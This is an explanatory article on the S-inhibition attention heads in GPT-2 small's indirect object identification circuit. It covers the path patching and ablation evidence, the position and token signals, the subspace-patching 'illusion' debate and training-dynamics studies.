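# S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification circuit

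## What is the indirect object task, and how is a head's role in it traced?

S-inhibition heads are four attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They help the model continue a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the expected word, "Mary". The four heads carry information about the repeated name, John, to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from John and towards Mary. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described these heads as part of a larger account of how the model finds the answer. The paper is a work of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to recover the algorithms inside trained neural networks.

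### The parts of the model

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so the final vector is the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. The model converts the final vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

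Attention heads move information between positions. At each position $i$ a head computes three vectors from the residual stream $x_i$: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$, where the $W$ matrices are fixed after training. The match between the query at one position and the keys at that position and earlier ones sets the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one. The head then adds

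$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

to the residual stream at position $i$. Queries and keys therefore decide where a head attends, and values decide what it moves. As Elhage and colleagues stress, the two are separable. The heads in a layer also work independently of one another and their outputs simply add up, which is why it makes sense to study heads one at a time. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

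Attention weights are easy to over-interpret. A head that attends to the word "John" reads the residual stream at that position, which by the middle layers may hold much more than the word's identity, such as the fact that the same name appeared earlier.

Each layer also contains an MLP, a small network that transforms the residual stream at one position without looking at the others.

### The task and its score

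Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task of completing a two-name sentence with the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues call that name IO, for indirect object, and the repeated name S, for subject. In the example, IO is Mary and S is John. S1 and S2 are the positions of the first and second "John", S1+1 is the position just after S1 (here "went"), and END is the last token of the prompt, the final "to". Prompts that mention IO first, like the example, follow the pattern ABBA, and those that mention S first follow BABA.

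Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filled with names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from short lists of common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so that token positions line up across prompts.

The main measure is the logit difference, the logit of IO minus the logit of S. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities, so a positive value means that the model favours the right name. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the TransformerLens software library, gives an example. On a sentence ending "John gave a bottle of milk to", the logit is 18.09 for Mary (IO) and 15.35 for John (S). The difference of 2.74 makes Mary about 15 times as probable as John, with probabilities of 70% and 4.5%. Most of the remaining probability goes to words such as "the" and "them", which would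 also continue the sentence acceptably. The logit difference excludes these words and compares only the two names.

Across 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model ranked IO above S 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of IO was only 49% because the model also assigned probability to continuations other than the two names.

Later counts put the error rate somewhat higher than 0.7%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) reports 640 errors in 60,000 prompts, or 1.1%. The blogger ronakrm, in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ran the model on all roughly 9 million prompts that the BABA templates allow and found that it favoured the subject in 1.35% of them. These failures cluster on particular names. With Lisa as the subject and Katie as the indirect object, for example, the mean logit difference is 0.02. GPT-2 small therefore performs the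 task very reliably on average, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, but hardly performs it at all on some name pairs. Models from other training runs can also do the task. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed, and all six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate.

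### The proposed circuit

Wang and colleagues propose that the model follows a procedure of three steps:

1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Drop the name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

*Interpretability in the Wild* attributes these steps to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that together produce a behaviour. The circuit consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes. (The abstract of an earlier workshop version gives 28.) Most of the 26 matter at only one or two token positions, and the circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

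| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about S to the token after it, S1+1 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from S2 back to S1 and mark the name as repeated |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from S2 to S1+1 and supply much the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Attend from END to S2 and make the name movers attend less to the subject |
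| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend from END to a name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are disabled |

The circuit contains no MLPs because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, so their absence does not mean MLPs have no effect on the task. Disabling any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but disabling all the MLPs after the first layer together made the logit difference negative (-1.1).

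### Path patching

A head can affect the answer directly, by writing something to the residual stream that the output step reads, or indirectly, by changing what a later head does. Ordinary activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, runs the rest of the model, and measures the change in the answer. Every later component reacts to the replacement, so the measured change combines the direct effect with all the indirect ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that this method therefore cannot distinguish an arrangement in which A affects C only through B from one in which A affects C directly while B strengthens or weakens the signal.

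Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to tell such cases apart. It tests the route from one head, the sender, to a chosen receiver, which may be the query, key or value input of a later head or else the final residual stream. The procedure needs two prompts. One is an ordinary IOI prompt. The other uses the same template with three unrelated names, for example "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". It then goes as follows:

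1. Run the model on both prompts and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with every head frozen at its stored output for that prompt. The sender is the one exception: it gets its output from the three-name prompt. The MLPs recompute as usual.
3. During this run, record the input that now arrives at the receiver. With all the other heads frozen, it can differ from the original only because of the sender, whose changed output reaches the receiver through the residual stream and any MLPs on the way.
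4. Run the original prompt once more with no head frozen, but give the receiver the recorded input. Everything after the receiver reacts normally.
5. Compare the logit difference in this last run with that of the untouched model.

The comparison still uses the names from the original prompt, Mary and John. A large drop means the route from sender to receiver carried information the model needs to predict Mary over John. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

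The choice of the second prompt determines what the test can detect. No name occurs twice in the three-name prompt, so a head's output on it lacks three pieces of information: which name is repeated, where that name appeared earlier, and whether any name was repeated at all. If the second prompt were instead a normal IOI prompt with new names, with Bob rather than Charlie giving the drink, a head that only signals "this name has occurred before" would produce nearly the same output on both prompts. Patching it would change almost nothing, and the head would look irrelevant. The three-name prompt can detect such a head. It also keeps the template and grammar the same, so heads that track only grammar drop out of the results. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend changing all the names to find and confirm every component that matters, and making narrower changes to work out what each one tracks.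 A drop under the three-name prompt shows that a head carries relevant information, but not which of the three kinds.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) note in *IPE* that path patching takes four runs of the model to score a single connection, and that the score combines the effects of all the longer paths that share that connection. The sender's replacement output reflects everything that reached the sender from earlier layers, so the test doesn't show where the information came from. Finding the source requires making the sender the new receiver and repeating the search one step further back, as Wang and colleagues did. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, later generalised the method to test hypotheses about any set of complete paths from input to output.

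### Mean ablation

Wang and colleagues also disabled heads using a second intervention, mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over many reference prompts. The average keeps what is constant across those prompts but loses what varies, such as the particular name. They used the average instead of zero because later components may rely on a head's typical output as a fixed offset, and because they found that zeros gave noisy results.

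The reference prompts here also have three different names, because an average over ordinary IOI prompts, which all repeat a name, would still contain the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues also averaged separately within each template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

Path patching replaces a head's output with its output on one matched prompt and limits the effect of that change to one route through the model. Mean ablation removes the prompt-specific information from a head's output for every component that reads it. It is the natural way to test how the model, or a candidate circuit, performs without certain heads.

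### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues began their search at the output and worked backwards. They took the final residual stream at END as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender, which measures how much each head affects the two names' logits directly, rather than through later heads. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so in the intact model these two heads reduce the preference for the correct name.

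The three helpful heads attend from END to IO with an average probability of 0.59. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. Across 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They also tested the heads' weights separately from their attention. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that position, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. These heads are therefore called name mover heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 passed the same test with the sign reversed and are called negative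 name movers.

Others have found the same heads. The TransformerLens tutorial splits the final logit difference into each head's direct contribution, using just eight prompts, and finds that 9.6 and 9.9 contribute strongly positively and 10.7 and 11.10 strongly negatively. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, includes a replication that patched every head at the final token. It found all five heads, with the three name movers having the strongest effects in one direction and the two negative name movers the strongest in the other. Average attention to IO was 0.81 for head 9.9, 0.74 for 9.6 and 0.46 for 10.0.

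When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers at once by mean ablation, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In the *MURANO* replication it rose slightly, from 3.48 to 3.52. Wang and colleagues traced the recovery to other heads that change their behaviour once the name movers are gone. The backup name movers begin to supply the answer, the negative heads oppose it less, and 10.7 even starts to support it. The name movers are therefore not necessary for the right answer, though they contribute most to it directly in the undisturbed model. A search that relied on ablation alone could easily have missed them.

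A head that copies whatever it attends to would output John just as readily as Mary, and John appears in the prompt twice. Copying therefore doesn't explain the choice of name without an account of what makes the name movers attend to Mary.

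## Which heads are the S-inhibition heads, and how do they differ from duplicate-token heads?

The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so Wang and colleagues next looked for the heads that direct their attention. An earlier head can influence a name mover through the name mover's values, keys or queries. They ruled out the values and keys by argument, without running the experiment. The values appeared simply to copy names. The keys at IO ("Mary") can't carry information about John's second appearance, because it comes later in the sentence and GPT-2 reads from left to right. That left the queries, which the name movers compute at END, where information from the whole prompt is available.

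Wang and colleagues patched the path from each earlier head to the name movers' queries. Four heads caused a significant drop in the logit difference: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When all four were patched together, the name movers attended more to S1, the first "John", and less to IO. In the intact model, then, these four heads reduce the name movers' attention to S1, so Wang and colleagues named them S-inhibition heads.

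The four S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2 with an average probability of 0.51. They reduce the name movers' attention to S1 without attending to S1 themselves, so they must get its position from information at S2.

### Inhibiting attention, not the subject's score

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the four heads as reducing the likelihood that the model outputs the subject. This is correct but leaves out the mechanism. The S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing the name movers' queries, rather than by writing a vector at END that directly reduces the subject's logit. They did not stand out when Wang and colleagues first searched for heads that affect the logits directly, only when they searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries.

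The effect on a query is easy to write down. Let $s$ be the output of an S-inhibition head at END, and let $k_j$ be a name mover's key at position $j$. Leaving aside the model's normalisation of the residual stream, adding $s$ changes the name mover's attention score for position $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = \frac{(W_Q s)\cdot k_j}{8},$$

where 8 is the square root of the query's 64 dimensions. The ratio of attention on IO to attention on S1 is then multiplied by $e^{\Delta_{IO}-\Delta_{S1}}$. An S-inhibition head therefore helps whenever it lowers the score of S1 relative to that of IO. Because attention weights sum to one, attention that leaves S1 has to go elsewhere, and much of it goes to IO. The name mover copies less of John and more of Mary.

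The four heads may also have some direct effect. After disabling the three name movers, Wang and colleagues found S-inhibition heads among the heads that directly raised the logit difference, but they did not pursue this.

Other models have separate heads that lower the wrong name's logit directly. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found both S-inhibition heads and copy-suppression heads in Pythia, a family of open language models. Copy-suppression heads attend to a name that appeared earlier and lower its logit. In Pythia-160M, the name movers use the S-inhibition heads' output, but the copy-suppression heads do not.

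### What the S-inhibition heads read

Wang and colleagues repeated the search with the S-inhibition heads as receivers. No head had a significant direct effect through the receivers' queries. The values at S2 mattered most, and four heads affected them strongly. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 to S1, while 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to S1+1.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0 are duplicate-token heads. To test this outside the task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. They measured how much each head attended from a token in the second half to its copy in the first. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 had two of the three highest scores, so they don't need names or grammar to find repeated tokens.

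Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, and they depend on two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which copy information about S to the following position, S1+1. When "John" appears again, an induction head can match it to that copied information and attend to S1+1. In ordinary text, this helps the model predict that whatever followed "John" the first time will follow it again. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a pointer to S1. Wang and colleagues did not work out how that output becomes a pointer.

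Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have more diffuse attention and help through the S-inhibition heads' keys, which affect how strongly those heads attend to S2. Head 0.10 attends from S2 to S1 but also to the words between. It did not show up in the random-token test, but on web text it attends back to the earlier occurrence of a repeated name. Head 5.8 gives S1+1 less than 0.1 of its attention, and 5.9 also attends to tokens before S. Wang and colleagues call 0.10 a "fuzzy" duplicate-token head and the other two "fuzzy" induction heads, and suggest that all three amplify the position information. Oddly, heads 0.1 and 3.0 also act through the keys, but there they reduce the logit difference.

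To find out what information the duplicate-token and induction heads supply to the S-inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with those from altered sentences. Some sentences changed the position signal, for instance by swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Patching from these sentences lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from sentences that kept the positions but used a different name for S had an effect under 8% of that drop.

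The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore send the S-inhibition heads the position where the subject first appeared, and almost no information about which name it is. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the position and the name, though the position matters more. They presumably get the name from S2 itself, since the residual stream at the second "John" starts with the vector for that word.

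This test measures what happens when the heads' outputs change. It does not show how their weights produce those outputs, and Wang and colleagues list several checks that they left out for lack of time:

- whether the query and key weights of the duplicate-token heads respond to matching tokens, as a duplicate detector should
- whether the value and output weights of those heads copy information about position
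- whether the weights of the induction heads show the copying, and the dependence on previous-token heads, that the account requires

They also say that they do not understand the S-inhibition heads' own attention patterns, so the account explains what information these heads read from S2 better than it explains why they attend to it.

### The two classes compared

S-inhibition heads and duplicate-token heads both respond to the repeated name, John, and the model needs both classes to avoid predicting it. They act at different points on the same path, which carries information from S1 to S2 and then to END.

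| | Duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.1, 3.0 and the more diffuse 0.10 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Layers | 0 and 3 | 7 and 8 |
| Where active | S2 | END |
| Where they attend | S1 | S2 |
| What they write | Where the subject first appeared, which also marks it as repeated | Where the subject first appeared, and which name it is |
| What reads it | The S-inhibition heads, at S2: mainly their values, but their keys in the case of 0.10 | The name movers' queries at END |

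Tigges and colleagues used a different test for each class of head in Pythia. They classed a head as an S-inhibition head if ablating its signal lowered the logit difference through the name movers, reduced the name movers' attention to IO, and increased their attention to the subject. To find duplicate-token heads, they looked among the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads for those with above-average duplicate-token scores, then inspected the attention patterns by hand. They found S-inhibition heads in every model they analysed from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuit in Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, so a model can have S-inhibition heads without them, presumably because induction heads can supply the position instead.

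### How much each class matters

Wang and colleagues measured the importance of each class of heads inside the circuit while mean-ablating every head outside it. The circuit alone has a logit difference of about 3.10, 87% of the full model's 3.56. They then removed a whole class and restored its heads one at a time.

| Class removed | Logit difference left | After restoring one head |
|---|---|---|
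| S-inhibition (4 heads) | 0.24 | 1.01 (8.10), 0.92 (7.9), 0.86 (8.6), 0.43 (7.3) |
| Duplicate-token (3 heads) | 0.60 | 1.90 (0.1), 1.66 (0.10), 1.05 (3.0) |
| Induction (4 heads) | 0.97 | 2.12 (5.5), 1.46 (6.9) |
| Previous-token (2 heads) | 1.31 | 2.28 (4.11), 1.75 (2.2) |

Without its S-inhibition heads, the circuit's output barely favors Mary over John, and none of the four can replace the group alone. Head 7.3 contributes least, adding only 0.19 to Mary's lead when restored alone. The four separate gains total 2.26, less than the 2.86 lost by removing all four heads, so the heads contribute more together than they do separately.

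Removing the duplicate-token heads does nearly as much damage as removing the S-inhibition heads, and restoring head 0.1 alone recovers more than restoring any single S-inhibition head. The size of an effect therefore cannot show which class a head belongs to; that depends on where the head attends and which later heads read its output. The effects are similar because the S-inhibition heads pass on what the duplicate-token heads write, so removing either class keeps much the same information from the name movers. The amount lost also depends on what other routes remain. Without the duplicate-token heads, the induction heads can still supply the position of S1, but only the S-inhibition heads in the circuit carry the information from S2 to the name movers.

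These ablations were part of Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which checks whether every head in the circuit contributes something. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. The S-inhibition heads are well above this low threshold, with effects ranging from 5% for 7.3 to 22% for 8.10 in the figures above.

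The circuit did worse on completeness, which measures whether it includes everything the model uses. If a circuit is complete, removing the same heads from it and from the full model should leave similar logit differences. The logit differences stayed close when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, which suggests that the full model also depends heavily on the S-inhibition heads as a group. But when they searched for sets that maximized the gap, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, and one included 8.6, but Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. Components outside the 26 heads can evidently produce much of the logit difference when particular combinations are missing, so the ablation figures are more reliable for the circuit than for GPT-2 small.

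### Detection and suppression during training

*Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that models learned to detect a repeated name before they learned to suppress it, as might happen if the two are separate computations. Across 15 training runs, accuracy on the task fell below chance early in training and then recovered. During the dip, Pythia-160M chose the right name 41% of the time. Yet a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, could tell from the vector at S2 whether the name was a repeat with 99% accuracy. The S-inhibition heads had no large measurable effect at that stage. By the end of training, they contributed 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers.

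The same kind of probe reached about 89% on a randomly initialised model, so training accounts for only about ten points of the 99% figure. A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

In another experiment in the workshop paper, patching S2 with its state from a prompt in which the name did not repeat raised the logit difference by 0.94 during the dip and lowered it by 4.13 after recovery. The original information at S2 therefore hurt performance during the dip but was essential after recovery.

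Dahiya and Blondin (2026) expanded this work with additional controls in *Copying Before Suppression*. They reported a lowest accuracy of 31.7% in Pythia-160M. Their version of the S2 experiment gave almost the same reversal, from +0.953 to -4.123. But replacing the state at S2 with a random vector of the same length gave nearly the same values, +0.920 and -4.126. The reversal therefore shows that the state at S2 first hurts and later helps, but not that the information about repetition is the harmful part.

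They tested that information directly by subtracting from S2 the direction that a linear decoder used to recognise repeats. If the duplication signal had caused the errors, accuracy should have risen, but it fell to 23.0% at the strongest setting. Subtracting random directions changed little. The signal was therefore not causing the wrong answers, and may already have been helping a little.

Dahiya and Blondin trace at least part of the problem to heads that copy the repeated name, which the model learned to do before it learned to suppress that name. They selected 21 such heads in Pythia-160M and replaced their outputs at END with averages over prompts without a repeated name. This raised the logit difference by 0.804. When they changed the name the heads read at S1, the heads' support moved to the new name.

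The suppression came later, and much of it came from head 8.9. At the lowest point, less than 1% of this head's attention from END went to S2. A thousand training steps later the figure was 85%, and by the end of training it was 93%. Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged. The logit difference rose from -0.753 to +0.849, and accuracy rose to 68.7%. But amplifying the early head's output, even sixteenfold, left accuracy below chance.

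This transplant is better evidence than the probe that the two computations are separable. The transplanted head worked from the early model's own activations, so those activations already contained information that a trained suppressing head could use. The experiment does not show that this information was specifically about repetition. But when Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output in the fully trained model with its output on a prompt without a repeated name, the head's attention to S2 fell from 0.93 to 0.68, so at least part of that attention depends on repetition.

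Dahiya and Blondin chose head 8.9 for its total effect on the logit difference, not for its effect on the name movers' queries, and its output points strongly against the subject's logit. It is therefore not an S-inhibition head in the sense used for GPT-2 small. Their result supports the distinction between detecting a repeated name and suppressing it, but is only indirect evidence about the four heads that Wang and colleagues found.

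The same order appeared in two models with GPT-2 small's architecture that Stanford researchers had trained independently. At step 1,500, both models preferred the wrong name, and in each, replacing the output of the head that would later suppress that name most changed the logit difference by only about 0.002. By the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.93 in one model and 1.51 in the other. These heads, 10.10 and 10.7, are two layers after the last S-inhibition head in OpenAI's model.

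## What information do S-inhibition heads send to the name movers?

The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that Mary gets more attention than John. Their output could do this through two kinds of information, which Wang and colleagues call the token signal and the position signal. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so on its own it would make a name mover avoid attending to "John" wherever it occurred. The position signal identifies where that name first appeared, so on its own it would make a name mover avoid attending to that position, whatever name was there.

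### Separating the two signals

To measure each signal, Wang and colleagues used activation patching to replace the four heads' outputs with those from a different sentence. The replacement sentences came from six datasets, one for each combination of token and position signals. The token signal matched the original, identified an unrelated name, or was inverted to identify Mary. The position signal either matched the original or was inverted, since the repeated name can only come first or second.

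The table shows the results for a prompt that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave". The names in the first column illustrate each kind of replacement.

| Names in the replacement sentence | Position signal | Token signal | Measured logit difference | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | Original | Original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | Original | Random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
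| John and Mary … Mary | Original | Inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | Inverted | Original | -0.99 | -1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | Inverted | Random | -1.96 | -2.31 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Inverted | Inverted | -3.16 | -3.30 |

The last column comes from a formula that treats the two signals as separate contributions:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok}$$

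$S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position and -1 for the inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or -1 for the original, random or inverted name. With the original position and a random name, the formula gives 2.31 + 0 = 2.31, and the measured value is 2.45. With the position inverted and the name unchanged, it gives -2.31 + 0.99 = -1.32, and the measured value is -0.99. Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 7% of the normal logit difference. The measured value is higher than the fitted one in all six cells, by 0.28 on average, so a small part of the preference for Mary probably doesn't depend on these signals.

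The position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, whatever the token signal, which is enough to make John more likely than Mary. Inverting only the token signal leaves Mary clearly more likely. When both are inverted, the name movers attend to S1 and copy John, and the logit difference favours John almost as strongly as it normally favours Mary.

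### One direction in the residual stream

A signal with only two values could fit in a single direction of the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for such a direction. They used a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a vector. If $a$ and $b$ are the vectors for two prompts and $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

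$$b' = b + (v\cdot a - v\cdot b)\,v.$$

This gives $b$ the same value as $a$ along $v$ and leaves the rest of $b$ unchanged. They chose $v$ using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching it makes the model answer as if the first two names were in the other prompt's order. They tested $v$ on prompts with names, objects, places and templates not used in training.

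The main measure is the percentage fall in the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the subject's logit is higher on average. A second measure is how often a patch changed the model's answer to the subject.

| What they patched at END | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
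| Trained direction in that residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction that most shifts the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| All hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP | -8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The residual stream after layer 8 lies between the last S-inhibition heads and the first name movers. Patching one trained direction there lowered the logit difference by 140.7%. In the earlier experiment, inverting the position signal in all four heads lowered it by 128%, from 3.55 to -0.99. Patching one direction in this 768-dimensional space can therefore have at least as large an effect as inverting the heads' whole position signal.

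A large effect alone would be weak evidence, since DAS trains the direction to have one. Makelov and colleagues therefore calculated, without training on the model's answers, the direction along which a small change most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions. They also found that the S-inhibition heads write to the trained direction. When they removed the part of the trained direction that doesn't affect the name movers' queries, the effect was still 127.5%.

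### A direction that only seems to carry the signal

DAS also found a direction in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, and patching it lowered the logit difference by 46.7%. Yet patching all of those activations slightly improved the model's performance. Makelov and colleagues use a small network to explain how patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching all the activations that contain it.

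The network has three hidden units, which take the values $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. Its output is twice the second value plus the third, so it always equals $x$. The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant.

Suppose the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run with input 5. The patch uses the direction that combines the first two units equally:

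1. Before the patch, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). In the other run they are (5, 0, 5).
2. The first unit differs between the runs, so the two runs have different values along the chosen direction.
3. Matching those values adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input were 5, but the third unit still holds 1. The patch used variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one.

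The MLP's 3,072 hidden units feed 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of hidden activity don't affect its output. Removing the part of the trained direction that lies in these dimensions reduced its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They conclude that the apparent signal in the MLP is an "interpretability illusion". They accept that the MLP could instead contain two real signals that cancel out, but think this is less likely.

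Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Their group developed DAS, and they regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information. They point out that the small network's third unit, supposedly the true carrier of the information, fails the same test. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

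That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula requires a length of 1, and rescaling the vector to that length moves the output all the way to 5. Rescaling therefore removes the gap in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the gap larger. Their objection still matters, because the illusory direction without its disconnected part points exactly the same way, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in a network this small. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the labels in this example artificial, since a different choice of hidden coordinates would swap the roles.

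Wu and colleagues also criticise measuring a patch's effect by the percentage fall in logit difference. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch reduces it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% but the answer stays the same. They consider a direction that flips only 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything. But GPT-2 small starts from a logit difference of about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall divides the odds in favour of Mary by about five. The patch clearly changes the model's output, but that does not mean the MLP carries the signal in a normal run.

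The two groups disagree more about terminology than about GPT-2 small. Wu and colleagues trained their own directions and could flip about 70% of answers by intervening on the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4% by intervening on the MLP. They could flip 11% before layer 8 and 48% at the output of that layer's attention heads, so much of the usable signal arrives there.

No single head in layer 8 was enough to flip answers. Leaving out 8.6 or 8.10 lowered the flip rate most, but the two together flipped fewer than 20% of answers, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across the layer's heads. However, the flip rate misses partial effects, so a head that halved the logit difference every time could still score zero.

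They also found almost no position information before END, even with a direction that spanned 16 earlier tokens at layer 7. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that S-inhibition heads read the position at S2. One possible explanation is that the position takes up more than one direction there.

### Components in the heads' weights

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, started from the weights instead of training a direction. Singular value decomposition splits the product of a head's output and value matrices into 64 components:

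$$W_O W_V = \sum_{i=0}^{63} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component reads along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along one direction, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. Components are numbered from zero, so 8.10.1 is the second component of head 8.10.

Merullo and colleagues scored how strongly each component's output feeds into the matrix that sets the attention of name mover 9.9. Scores for whole heads were too noisy to identify the known connections. Component scores were much clearer, and one component stood out in each S-inhibition head: 7.3.1, 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1. The score of 8.6.2 was five standard deviations above the average for its head.

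They then deleted components one at a time and measured head 9.9's attention to IO minus its attention to S1. Deleting the top component reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. Keeping only the top component in each of the four heads preserved a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the full model. Keeping only component 0, the one with the largest $\sigma_i$, left a difference of 0.04, so the strongest part of a head's output is not the part that directs the name mover's attention.

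Next, they replaced a head's entire output with a fixed multiple of one component's output direction, so the replacement contained nothing from the prompt. For 8.10.1, moving the multiple one way made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and moving it the other way made the head avoid the second. This happened whether the first name was Mary or John. Control components had no such effect. This is strong evidence that the direction can carry position without a name.

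When Merullo and colleagues patched the components between matched prompts, the logit difference fell by 97.5% and 35% of the answers flipped. They compare this with a baseline of -8% from patching the whole layer 8 MLP, which nobody would expect to work. A fairer comparison is patching the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention, which lowered the logit difference by 111.5% and flipped 45.1% of the answers. By that standard, the components carry most of the position signal. The illusion is also less of a concern here, since the components come from the weights rather than from a search for directions that change the answer.

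The same method found a two-dimensional channel from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 feed strongly into component 7.9.6, and on long sequences of random tokens their directions largely separate repeated tokens from the rest. Adding this signal at IO or S1, just before the S-inhibition heads, changed which name head 9.9 avoided. This experiment shows that later heads respond to the signal, but it doesn't reproduce the signal's usual route, because head 3.0 normally writes it at S2.

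### Longer lists and ordinary text

IOI prompts contain only two candidate names. To test more candidates, Merullo and colleagues created the laundry list task. Each prompt lists objects to buy, such as a plate, a pear, a pen and a textbook, then repeats all but one in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. They made 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, much as they attend to the repeated name in IOI.

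Changing one component could move head 9.9's attention only between the first and last objects. Changing one component in each of heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 at the same time gave much finer control. (Head 7.3 was left out because it had the least effect.) The three-dimensional space of settings divided into regions, and the settings in each region directed attention to a particular place in the list. As lists grew longer, the regions for the middle objects shrank, and at around nine or ten objects they began to break up.

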